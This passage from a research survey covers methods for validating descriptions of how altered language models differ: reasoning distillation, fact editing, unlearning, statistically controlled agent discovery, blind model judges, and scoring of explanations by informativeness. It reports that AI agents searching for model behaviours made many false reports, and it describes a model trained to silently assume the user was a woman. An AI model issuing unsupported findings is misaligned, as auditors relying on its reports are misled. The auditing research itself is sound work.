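The same procedure gave lower scores for three real alterations: training a Llama model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning distillation), editing ten facts stored in a model, and trying to remove a model's knowledge of Harry Potter. The scores are averages over three runs.

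| Alteration | Prompts | Descriptions that passed | AUC in own context | AUC in other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | attitudes and traits | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| Reasoning distillation | Wikipedia openings | 25 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| Ten edited facts | attitudes and traits | 41 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| Ten edited facts | Wikipedia openings | 37 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
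| Forgetting Harry Potter | attitudes and traits | 0 of 135 | none | none |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | Wikipedia openings | 10 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 |

The test accepted none of the 135 descriptions the proposer wrote of how forgetting Harry Potter had changed the model's attitudes, which is encouraging.

However, the researchers note that a pass shows only that a description helps a judge tell the models apart, not that every clause of it is accurate. One accepted description of the distilled model mentions step-by-step reasoning, ethical limits, transparency and trust, and contrasts them with the original model's digressions and sweeping claims. A judge could do well by looking only for step-by-step reasoning, so the description could pass even if its other clauses were inaccurate.

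Selecting for generality can also make the output more repetitive. The researchers normally instruct the proposer not to repeat differences it has already reported. When they removed this instruction for the distilled model, average AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.76 in the descriptions' own contexts and from 0.64 to 0.69 in others. They attribute this to the proposer repeatedly choosing the easiest differences. They kept the instruction despite the lower scores because an auditor learns little from reading the same broad difference in 50 wordings.

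*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested two methods on a model that had learned in training to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Both reported real differences, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to bring it out. Held-out prompts from the same collection could confirm the side effects of the training but were unlikely to reveal the assumption.

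### A guarantee on the share of false descriptions

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a fixed batch of descriptions, but when an AI agent investigates a model, the number of ideas isn't known in advance. The agent tries an idea, looks at the results, then drops the idea or tests it further. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable such agents are without statistical control and proposes a method, DISCO, to fix this.

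The researchers gave agents five tasks, such as finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, or prompts for which an image generator draws too many right-handed people. They then tested each pattern that an agent reported finding with 100 new queries. On average across the tasks, between 40% and 95% of an agent's reports were false, depending on how it searched.

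The simplest remedy is to spend half of the queries on finding patterns and half on testing them. The tests use e-values, numbers that average at most 1 when a description is false. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the description is true. If it is false, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so a large sum is evidence that it is true. Someone who tests at most $\bar K$ descriptions and wants a false discovery rate of at most $\alpha$ accepts the $k$ descriptions with the largest e-values, for the largest $k$ at which

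$$\frac{k\,E^{[k]}}{\bar K} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. With 20 descriptions and $\alpha = 0.1$, a single success needs an e-value of 200, but five successes need only 40 each. The rule holds however much the descriptions overlap, which matters for lists that contain both "contains a table" and "uses structured formatting". It brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target, but the agents also made 36% fewer true discoveries.

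Part of that loss comes from having to fix $\bar K$ beforehand. If an agent could test 20 descriptions but tests only 10, the threshold is twice as high as it needs to be. DISCO instead uses the number actually tested. In each round, the agent chooses a new or old description and sends the model a batch of queries. It then multiplies the description's running product by the resulting e-value. The agent stops testing a description when the product reaches a ceiling (50 in the experiments) or after a set number of rounds (three).

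The difficulty is that an agent who sees all the results might test more or fewer descriptions depending on how well the false ones happen to be doing, which would invalidate the rule. In its basic form, DISCO therefore shows the agent only a rough grade for each running total when it chooses what to test, and never the model's outputs. Madras and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \alpha\,E_A + \bar K\,P_H.$$

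Here $E_A$ is the largest average total that a false description can have if it never reaches the ceiling, and $P_H$ is the chance that a false description reaches it. Simulation gives both numbers. The proof assumes that the p-values behave in a known way for false descriptions and that the model's output depends only on the current query. The experiments used a tighter version that the researchers calculate after the run, and it holds with about 97% probability.

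The table shows the average number of true discoveries per run, with the estimated false discovery rate in brackets. The limit was 10% for every method except the first.

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that keeps a research log, no control | 4.0 (27%) | 3.5 (53%) |
| The same agent, with e-value testing | 3.0 (2%) | 2.4 (10%) |
| DISCO | 7.1 (under 1%) | 6.9 (1%) |
| Testing each description separately | 7.9 (1%) | 5.9 (1%) |

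DISCO made more than twice as many true discoveries as the same agent with ordinary e-value testing. But the last method does about as well overall without correcting for the number of descriptions tested, so most of the improvement in these tasks seems to come from gathering evidence in batches and dropping weak ideas early. The correction mattered in a simulated search where true patterns were rare, because testing each description separately exceeded the limit, while DISCO stayed within it.

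Statistical control also can't make up for unclear wording. In the task about right-handed people, one method's estimated false discovery rate was still 29% even with e-value testing. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the simpler methods produced descriptions that nobody could verify properly. They also caution that a pattern may not hold if the prompts are written differently, so their guarantee covers new items but not new settings.

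### Restatements and catch-alls stay general

If the verifier knows the sources, "was written by model A" stays perfectly valid on new responses to prompts about any subject, so it generalizes better than any informative description. "Is better" also stays valid if the verifier is lenient. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every new response comes with its source label. The judge in the persona experiment couldn't have been misled this way, but only because it didn't know the sources, and hiding them would have worked equally well on the discovery sample.

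A researcher who measured only coverage would likewise find that "is a response" holds perfectly in every new setting. The description "contains news from 2008" also still sorts new articles, as long as each one opens with its date.

### True differences in one narrow setting

Requiring descriptions to generalize also rejects some that are worth keeping. After the ten facts were edited, the model often turned entertainers into political figures, exiles or prisoners, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits gave Tirana, the Albanian capital, as the place where a theatre director died. The description of this tendency had an AUC of 0.88 on held-out prompts from its own context (openings about entertainers) and 0.56 in the other contexts. A rule requiring at least 0.60 in every context would have discarded one of the most specific findings in the study.

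The model made to forget Harry Potter also left sentences blank or completed them vaguely and wrongly, but the test detected this almost only with the Wikipedia openings. Anyone who required the change to appear with statements about attitudes too would have concluded that the alteration had no side effects. Such a mistake is most serious when the narrow behaviour is harmful.

Defenders of the view can reply that these descriptions are general once they include the condition under which they hold. "Describes people as political exiles" fails on most prompts, but "when asked about an entertainer, describes the person as a political exile" applies only to prompts about entertainers, and anyone can test it on entertainers the proposer never saw. In Madras and colleagues' method, hypotheses specify both the kind of input and the behaviour, for example that the model's summaries of famous novels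 exceed 100 words more than 20% of the time.

Sometimes the condition under which a description holds is itself the finding. When the analysis accounts for which party is in control, "I ask unanimous consent" is a sign of that party's speech rather than of Republican speech, and this holds whichever party has the majority. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes this kind of adjustment before any descriptions are written. It extends HypotheSAEs, which selects the text features that best predict an outcome and has a language model describe them. The extension selects features only after accounting for background variables that the researcher names.

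Descriptions that apply only under a condition are harder to score. Suppose 2% of prompts concern entertainers, and model A calls the person an exile in 70% of its answers to them, while model B does so in 10%. Within the condition, the validity is 0.60. Over all prompts, "is about an entertainer and calls the person an exile" is true of 1.4% of A's responses and 0.2% of B's, so its validity is 0.012. If the verifier instead reads the description as "if the response is about an entertainer, it calls the person an exile", every response about anything else satisfies it. It is then true of 99.4% of A's responses and 98.2% of B's. The validity is still 0.012, but the coverage is now nearly complete for both models, as it would be for a catch-all. A fair report therefore gives both the validity within the condition and how often the condition applies.

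Testing a narrow condition also takes more data. To get 500 relevant responses from each model, a researcher needs 25,000 ordinary prompts, or 500 new ones about entertainers. If only one prompt meets the condition, the description can't be tested on new prompts and is no better than an entry in the list of 40 cases.

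## The view that a person must be able to check each description blind

On this view, a description counts only if someone who sees a single item, but not its source, can say whether the description is true of it. This requirement rules out "was written by model A". Testing that description on new responses would not rule it out, because it would still be true of exactly the ones model A wrote.

This view rests on the idea that words like "positive" and "friendly" mean whatever readers take them to mean, since no formal rule determines when a text fits them. In their 2022 paper, Zhong and colleagues defined one text as more positive than another if people consider it so, which in practice meant a majority vote among crowdworkers. If people can't apply a description without looking up where a text came from, it describes the records rather than the text.

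### What hiding the source achieves

Suppose someone has to decide, without seeing the labels, whether "was written by model A" is true of each of the 2,000 responses in the running example. They can only guess from the text, so the restatement's validity can't exceed the total variation distance of 0.50, and for most readers it will be far lower. If a reader guesses a share $r$ of the responses correctly, the validity is $2r - 1$. A reader who has never used either model will be right about half the time, so the validity will be about 0. For a reader who is right 60% of the time, it is 0.20. "Contains a table or declines the request" keeps its validity of 0.40, because anyone can see a table or a refusal.

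However, completeness also reaches 100% at 0.50, so a reader who knew both models well enough to guess correctly 75% of the time, the best anyone could do, would score the restatement as 100% complete. Blinding limits a restatement to what the reader could already tell from the text, so it works best with readers who don't know the models. Blinding also doesn't lower the score of a list of A's responses, since a reader can match a text to the list without knowing which model wrote it.

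### Blinding in current systems

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a judge model reads a prompt, the two models' responses and up to ten descriptions. For each description it answers "1", "2" or "N/A", without knowing which model the description is supposed to fit. The program randomly swaps the order of the two responses half the time and accounts for the swap when it reads the answer. The judge's instructions also forbid inferring which models wrote the responses or using outside knowledge.

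The blind judge in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* uses a description as a clue to rate how well a response matches Model 1 as opposed to Model 2, not whether the description is true of the response. A plain restatement wouldn't help the judge, so it would score at chance. "Model 2 learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning" might score well with a judge that can recognize DeepSeek-R1's writing, though few people could apply it to a single response.

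A judge told not to infer which model wrote a text may still use what it recognises. Researchers could measure this by adding "was written by model A" to the descriptions that the blind judge checks. Any validity that description gets must come from clues in the text.

### How the source leaks

A response reveals its source most plainly when it names its maker, as in "I was developed by" followed by a company's name. Researchers can remove some clues like this in advance. In the experiment with planted personas, they told the altered model not to mention the survey, its instructions or the fact that it was taking on a perspective. When the same researchers tested the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they let it reason before answering, then deleted the reasoning so that the judge saw only the answer. For company names, substituting a neutral placeholder would be enough. But each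 deletion risks hiding something a good description should mention, such as a model's habit of introducing itself.

Style is harder to remove. Dunlap and colleagues note that regular users can often tell which model wrote a response. They also trained a simple classifier whose only input was how two responses compared on a handful of traits, such as humour and formatting. It matched the responses to the right models 80% of the time in general conversation, 97% in solutions to maths problems and 99% in image captions. A judge model that detects the same traits may also identify the source, and Dunlap and colleagues warn that such judges can favour their own outputs.

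A model judge can also favour one model's texts more than people do. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and a model judge scored work that participants had produced with models from the GPT and Claude families. The judge's average was 3.85 for GPT and 3.56 for Claude, a gap of 0.29, while the human averages were 3.52 and 3.40, a gap of 0.12. These figures don't show whether the judge recognised the models or preferred one style. Either way, a description such as "is well written" would have seemed more valid by the judge's scores than by the human raters' scores.

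Human readers can be misled in the same way. Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared women's and men's written accounts of happy moments and found that the women's mentioned children or family more often. They caution that crowdworkers who associate women's activities with family might find such mentions where there are none. A crowdworker can make that mistake without seeing a label, by guessing the writer's gender.

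### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Human checks are expensive. Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 on crowdworkers to check 21 descriptions, or about $70 each, using fewer than 200 texts per description. The pipeline for finding side effects of altering a model cost about nine cents per description in API calls, including the cost of writing the description. Most systems therefore use a model as the verifier, which leaves open whether its answers match those people would give.

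In 2023, thirteen of the 21 descriptions passed the human check. The table gives the validity of five of them according to the model verifier and to people.

| Description | More common in | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| argues for fair treatment of immigrants | Obama's speeches, compared with Trump's | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | Trump's speeches, compared with Obama's | 0.19 | 0.09 |
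| has an informal tone | examples that one of two language classifiers got wrong | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| mentions lack of legroom | reviews of Air Canada's low-cost airline | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| mentions children or family | women's happy moments | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The model's figure is higher every time, and more than double in four cases out of five. The scale may explain part of the gap, because the crowdworkers rated how certain they were, and hesitant answers bring the two averages closer together. The rank correlation between the two sets of figures was 71%, so the verifier ranked the descriptions fairly well. But completeness depends on the size of the validity as well as the ranking. If the ceiling for the speeches were 0.50, the first description would account for 70% of the difference by the model's figure and 32% by the crowdworkers' figure.

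The gap between model and human judgments grew when Zhong and colleagues trained a proposer to satisfy its own verifier. They had a smaller model, Flan-T5, suggest descriptions for groups of four texts, score its own suggestions, and learn from the highest-scoring ones. Average validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37 by the model's own scoring, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 according to crowdworkers, a fifth of the gain the model reported. Zhong and colleagues took the small human gain as early evidence that the training worked, and expected better verifiers to narrow the gap.

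Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judge models typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time on the concrete question of whether a response complies or refuses, though less often in Igbo. This suggests a current judge could apply "declines the request" well, at least in widely used languages.

*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) explains a more formal check, the alternative annotator test. At least three people label the same items. The test sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people, with an allowance (usually 15 percentage points for skilled annotators) because human labour costs more. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*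 (2026) applied the test to a judge that compared pairs of neuron descriptions. On average, the judge did at least as well as the person set aside on 89.7% of items, and the person did at least as well as the judge on 88.5%.

Overall agreement is still a poor guide to validity, which depends on where the mistakes fall. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of responses could be wrong about 30% of A's responses and none of B's. If every mistake were a wrong yes, the description's validity would be 0.30 too high. Mistakes spread evenly over both models would shrink the validity instead. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about test items that pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. It examines which items have labels that people reject and how the conclusions change when a model does the checking, rather than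 overall agreement. According to its title, the resulting tests are easier for language models.

The results also depend on the judge. The researchers who edited ten facts in a model repeated their analysis with two other judges. The average number of accepted descriptions per set of prompts fell from 29 with the original judge to 14 with one and 17 with the other. All three judges agreed on which alterations had changed a model most, but their ratings of individual responses to the edited model correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6.

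### Vague descriptions

Model judges and people agree less as a description gets vaguer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model labels on 99 samples of a model's written reasoning. The labels matched 89% of the time on whether the reasoning included any double-checking of the verdict (kappa 0.65), and 79% of the time on whether the double-checking was strong or weak (kappa 0.58). *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people rate each turn of a conversation, and its judge did somewhat worse on turns where the raters disagreed.

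Concrete wording doesn't guarantee agreement, however. The two judge models in Dunlap and colleagues' system agreed well on which response used more humour (kappa 0.62), but poorly on which used more personal pronouns (0.32), even though a word count could settle that. The highest kappa, 0.90, was for step-by-step detail in maths solutions. The judges were small models from 2024, and Dunlap and colleagues admit that the models were often wrong.

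People also disagree with each other. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and a model judge rated 100 responses from 1 (strongly rejects the limitation) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The judge's ratings exactly matched one student's 80% of the time and the other's 62%, but the students' ratings matched each other only 56% of the time. The judge would look like an excellent substitute for either student, even though the students often disagreed about what they had read.

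*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to forced choices. A reader may think that both yes and no are reasonable answers to "is this toxic?" but has to choose one, and people and judge models may settle such cases differently. The researchers propose asking readers for every answer they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by the usual agreement checks performed 34% worse than the one they would have selected by accounting for these doubtful cases.

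Doubtful cases can change a completeness score considerably. Suppose 200 responses from each model are clearly friendly, and another 300 from A and 100 from B could be judged either way. The validity of "is friendly" is 0.20 if a reader counts all the doubtful cases as friendly and 0 if the reader counts none. With a ceiling of 0.50, the description accounts for either 40% of the difference or none of it, and neither judgment is a mistake. Reporting the range would be more honest than choosing one figure.

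A model verifier tends to hide the range of ways people can read a description. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses OpenAI's proposed criteria for detecting political bias, which rely on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints". Political traditions understand these terms differently, but a judge model has to adopt one reading to give a score. Anyone who sees only the score can't tell which reading the model used.

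### Predicting one model from the other

Another way to test a description is to see whether it helps someone predict what a model will do, rather than whether it is true of an item. Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) did this in *VERBA* with pairs of simple classifiers, such as two decision trees that predict from a donor's record whether they will give blood again. The classifiers in each pair were about equally accurate but disagreed on, for example, 20–25% of cases. A language model read sample cases with both sets of answers and described how the classifiers differed. A second language model, the evaluator, then received the description, new cases and one classifier's answers, and had to predict the other classifier's answers.

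Doda and colleagues report three measures, each averaged over both directions of prediction. Match accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct when the two classifiers agree, mismatch accuracy is the share that are correct when they disagree, and overall accuracy covers all cases. The table gives results for the blood donors, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the descriptions. The overall figures are calculated assuming the classifiers disagree in 22.5% of cases.

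| What the description compares | Match | Mismatch | Overall | Match + mismatch − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regressions | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Decision trees | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Small neural networks | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Decision trees, with their rules shown to Gemini | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| No description: copy the other classifier | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

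The last row shows why overall accuracy is misleading. An evaluator that ignored the description and copied the answers it had would be right in 78% of cases, so 80% is only a small improvement. On a harder dataset about cars, with four possible answers, overall accuracy with the descriptions of decision trees was about 68%, which is worse than copying.

Mismatch accuracy is more informative but has the opposite weakness, because an evaluator that always predicted disagreement would score 1 on the blood donors. The final column corrects for both weaknesses. With only two possible answers, it is the validity of the evaluator's prediction "the classifiers disagree here". For the decision trees, the evaluator predicted disagreement in 70% of the cases where the classifiers disagreed and in 17% of the cases where they agreed, a difference of 0.53.

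All three kinds of empty description fail this test. Neither "These answers come from the second classifier" nor "the second classifier is better" helps the evaluator, and a list of past cases doesn't help with new ones. But the evaluator was Llama 3.3 70B, not a person, and the descriptions could include exact ranges of numbers, which are more tedious for people to apply than for a program. People also couldn't predict a chatbot's long answer word for word. The nearest equivalent would be to show a reader A's response and two others, and ask which of the two is B's.

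### What some readers cannot check

Even careful readers disagree about how to apply some words. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues cited research showing that people from different social backgrounds disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. If one group finds 20% of A's responses and 5% of B's offensive, and another group finds 5% of each offensive, the validity is 0.15 for the first group and 0 for the second. A majority vote would give the figure for whichever group had more members on the panel. Reporting a figure for each group is better, and the disagreement may be the most useful thing to learn about the two models.

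Other descriptions are clear but take expertise to check. Zhong and colleagues give the example of whether someone's account of taking a drug mentions psychedelics, which requires medical training to judge. They left such descriptions out of their human check, so their comparison of the model verifier with people covers only what ordinary readers can judge. The need for expertise is an objection to using crowdworkers more than to blinding, since a doctor can read an account without knowing which dataset it came from.

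A blind reader should be free to use any knowledge about the world, except knowledge of where the text came from. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* reports that an altered model invented facts more often, but the judge that confirmed this was instructed not to use outside knowledge. Nobody can recognise an invented fact from the text alone unless the text contradicts itself.

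The hardest cases are differences that nobody can put into words. Zhong and colleagues mention Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can express. A regular user may recognise model A by a rhythm in its sentences that they can't describe. A list of descriptions that omits this rhythm should score below 100%, because the difference is real and the ceiling includes it.

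## The view that a description must add to what the reader knows

On this view, whether a description is informative depends on the reader, so its score should depend on what that reader wants to find out and already believes. Someone comparing the news of 2008 with the news of 2007 learns nothing from "contains news from 2008", even though the description is short, stays valid on new articles, and is easy for a blind reader to check if every article opens with its date. Similarly, someone comparing high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones already knows which set "achieves higher scores".

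Data mining researchers call this subjective interestingness. *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness* (2010) traces the concept to 1995 work by Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, and explains that the aim is to find departures from what the user already knows rather than patterns that follow from it. *Cube Interestingness* (2022) distinguishes novel patterns, which are new to the user but consistent with what they know, from surprising ones, which contradict what they know or expect.

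*A Subjective Interestingness measure for Business Intelligence explorations* (2019) describes a general framework by De Bie, which looks for the patterns that improve the user's beliefs most while demanding the least effort. In its usual form, the score is

$$\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{pattern})}{\text{description length}},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the user gave to the pattern before seeing it. If a reader was 95% sure that model A uses more tables than model B, confirming it gives them 0.07 bits of information. A reader who thought it only 5% likely gets 4.3 bits. Every reader is certain that model A wrote model A's responses, so a membership restatement gives 0 bits and scores zero, however short it is.

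Applying this view requires knowing what a reader believes, which is hard to find out. *Mining Subjectively Interesting Attributed Subgraphs* (2019) has users state some of their beliefs, then uses the maximum-entropy probability distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond those beliefs. Systems that describe differences between texts mostly use simpler substitutes. They ask the reader for a goal, or compare each description with one known to tell the reader nothing.

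### Relevance to a stated goal

Zhong and colleagues (2023) rated each hypothesis from 0 to 2 for relevance to the user's goal. If the goal is to compare the writing style of two sets of essays, "write in first person" gets a 2 because it describes style. "Use the word 'I'" gets a 1 because it only hints at style, and "argue for abortion" gets a 0. The table shows how the ratings changed when the proposer's prompt included the goal.

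| Prompt | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Rated 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the goal | 79% | 9% | 12% | 1.68 |
| Without the goal | 52% | 16% | 32% | 1.20 |

The three raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.56), but each one's ratings showed that including the goal helped, as did ratings from crowdworkers and three language models. Ratings like these can show which of two prompts is better, but they are less reliable for judging a single description, and a completeness score depends on such judgments. Suppose one rater considers "declines the request" relevant and another doesn't. If only relevant descriptions count, the honest pair in the running example accounts for 80% of the difference according to the first rater and 56% according to the second.

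A relevance rating can also fail to catch a description that partly restates what the reader already knows. Anyone comparing complaints about two airlines would give "Mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful" a 2, although its validity comes entirely from the airline's name.

To avoid relying on raters, Zhong and colleagues also generated 300 problems with known answers. In each, two collections of texts differed in two ways, chosen from topic, genre and language, and the stated goal concerned only one of them. For example, a user might want to know how the topics differ when one collection is mostly about sports and in English, and the other is mostly about art and in French. The unwanted difference always separated the collections completely, whereas the wanted property held for between 60% and 100% of the texts. "Is in English" therefore has a validity of 1, and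 a system that ranks descriptions only by validity will place it at least as high as "is sports-related".

A language model judged whether each system's answer meant the same as the wanted one. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Proposer | Verifier | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | no | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-3 | yes | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-3 | no | 4% | 1% |

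These figures are from 2023 and are a poor guide to what current proposers can do. But GPT-4 still missed the wanted difference in 73% of the problems when it had the goal and a verifier, so stating the goal wasn't enough.

### Findings nobody asked for

Judging descriptions by their relevance to a stated goal can exclude the most important difference. Suppose a developer asks how a new model's formatting has changed, and the model has also begun refusing medical questions. "Declines the request" would get a 0 for relevance, and the list of descriptions could look complete without it. Even in the synthetic problems, a user who didn't know that half of the texts were in French would probably want to hear that first.

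Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, do without a goal. Their system searches a dataset for findings that change a language model's mind. It asks the model $n$ times whether a hypothesis is true, then shows it the results of a statistical analysis and asks another $n$ times. If the model says yes $k_1$ times before and $k_2$ times after, its beliefs are

$$\text{prior} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_1,\; 1 + n - k_1), \qquad \text{posterior} = \mathrm{Beta}(1 + k_1 + k_2,\; 1 + 2n - k_1 - k_2).$$

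The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. The score counts only if the average belief crosses 0.5. If a model is asked ten questions each time and goes from two yes answers to ten, its average belief rises from 0.25 to 0.59, so the finding counts as surprising. A model asked whether model A wrote model A's responses would answer yes every time, so the restatement would score zero.

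People with graduate degrees in science or engineering found 67% of the findings identified as surprising to be so, compared with 15% when the model's ratings of interestingness guided the search. So a system can look for what is new to a reader without knowing the reader's question, although it has to assume that the reader's beliefs roughly match the model's.

Readers' beliefs also change as they read a list of descriptions. Zhong and colleagues' system sometimes reported nearly the same finding twice, such as rude, unprofessional staff and rude, unhelpful staff. Either description may be informative on its own, but the second adds almost nothing to the first.

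Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found the same problem in AutoDiscovery, which compared every finding with the model's original beliefs. They instead gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprising findings fell from 85 to 53. This is a net decrease, because the earlier findings sometimes misled the model and made a result more surprising. Experts confirmed that some of the original surprises were redundant, judging that earlier findings were informative about 29.5% of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 25% of 32 in social science.

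A completeness score for a whole set of descriptions already avoids this double counting, because it evaluates them together. But it doesn't account for what the reader knew before reading the first one.

### Comparison with an empty reason

Restatements cause a similar problem for researchers who evaluate the reasons that language models give for their answers. A common test is whether a second model can predict the answer from the reason, but a reason that only repeats the answer passes this test perfectly.

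Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with this by constructing an empty reason for comparison. They combine the question and the answer into one sentence. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty reason is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A real reason gets credit only for what it adds:

$$\mathrm{REV}(x, y, r) = \log g[r, b](y) - \log g'[b](y).$$

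Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $r$ the real reason and $b$ the empty one. The evaluator $g$ is a language model trained to produce the answer from both reasons, and $g'$ is a copy trained to produce it from the empty reason alone. If $g$ gives the answer a probability of 0.8 and $g'$ gives it 0.4, the real reason scores $\log 2$, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. The empty reason contains the answer, but $g'$ can still give it a probability below 1 because nothing marks which words are the answer.

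Carefully written human reasons for a set of common-sense questions had an average REV score of 0.79. Human reasons from an older collection with known quality problems averaged 0.24, below the 0.41 for model-written reasons for the same questions. A third collection, in which most reasons followed a template such as "A implies B", averaged 0.08. Two earlier scores, which compared a model's accuracy with and without the reason, were high even for the empty sentences. Crowdworkers who rated the reasons for 230 questions ranked the four sources in the same order as REV.

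REV doesn't measure whether a reason is true or whether the answer is correct. GPT-3 and another model, LaMDA, had similar average REV scores (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only one way of constructing the empty reason.

### When the baseline gives the answer away

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RORA* that this choice of baseline can make the score meaningless. If the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the empty reason "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already gives the evaluator the answer, "true". A real reason then has little or no uncertainty left to remove, so even an excellent one can score about zero.

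They also point out that REV's evaluators never receive the question itself. In their experiment, a reason that merely restated the question scored 0.436, although any human reader would already have the question.

Their own method keeps the question as the baseline and removes the leaked answer from the reason. If $R_L$ is the part of the reason $R$ that gives away the answer $Y$ to a question $X$, the aim is to measure

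$$S(R) = I_{\mathcal V}(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X),$$

the information about the answer that a given family of models $\mathcal V$ can extract from the rest of the reason, once it has read the question.

To find the leaks, Jiang, Lu and colleagues train a small model to predict the answer from the reason alone. This model is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on most are probably leaks, such as "True" in "The answer is True". A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. Each reason then has one version that suggests "true" and another that suggests "false", while the correct answer stays the same.

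Finally, they train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using words whose connection to the answer changes from one version to another. The score is the average of

$$\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\Phi$ is this evaluator and $\Theta$ is a model that sees only the question. Blanking out the leaked words would have been simpler, but in pilot experiments models worked out some of the missing words from the grammar around them.

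The table compares how four kinds of reason score on true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. The scales differ, so only the order within each column matters.

| Reason | No correction for leaks | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant facts, chosen by people | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| the same facts, then the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| question and answer combined | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
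| the answer only | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV ranks the bare answer first and the relevant facts last. RORA scores both reasons with the facts far above the two without them, and adding the answer hardly changes its score. REV also ranks the reasons sensibly on multiple-choice questions, where the empty sentence doesn't settle the answer. RORA's scores for individual reasons correlated better with crowdworkers' ratings, at a modest 0.36 against 0.05 for REV. The penalty also needs tuning. If it is too weak, leaks still raise the score, and if it is very strong, the evaluator ignores nearly everything and all scores approach zero.

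### Readers who already know something

More recent work replaces the empty sentence with the reader's own unaided guess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 language models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Another model, the predictor, saw one question and answer and had to predict what the first model would say about a similar patient. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

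$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model. Other papers have adopted similar comparisons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict answers with and without an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares a predictor trained with explanations to one trained without them.

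The normalised gain has the same form as the completeness measure that Fudenberg and colleagues use in economics, with the reader's unaided guess as the naive rule. It therefore measures how much the explanations help a particular reader, not a true value that is the same for every reader. Averaged over the 18 models, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor, Qwen3-32B, from 65.0% to 76.9%, removing 34% of its errors. They raised the accuracy of a stronger predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, from 79.4% to 84.2%, removing 23% of its errors.

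The score also depends on what the reader sees beforehand. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for one family of models without showing the predictor the first answer. The smallest model's explanations, which had looked poor, now gave the largest gain. That model nearly always chose the same answer, so a predictor who had seen one of its answers needed little explanation.

The gain in prediction accuracy from an explanation can shrink because the behaviour being explained has become more ordinary. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to act in line with its own descriptions of what it will do. Training the model's behaviour raised the accuracy of predictions made without its explanation from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the explanation to improve them.

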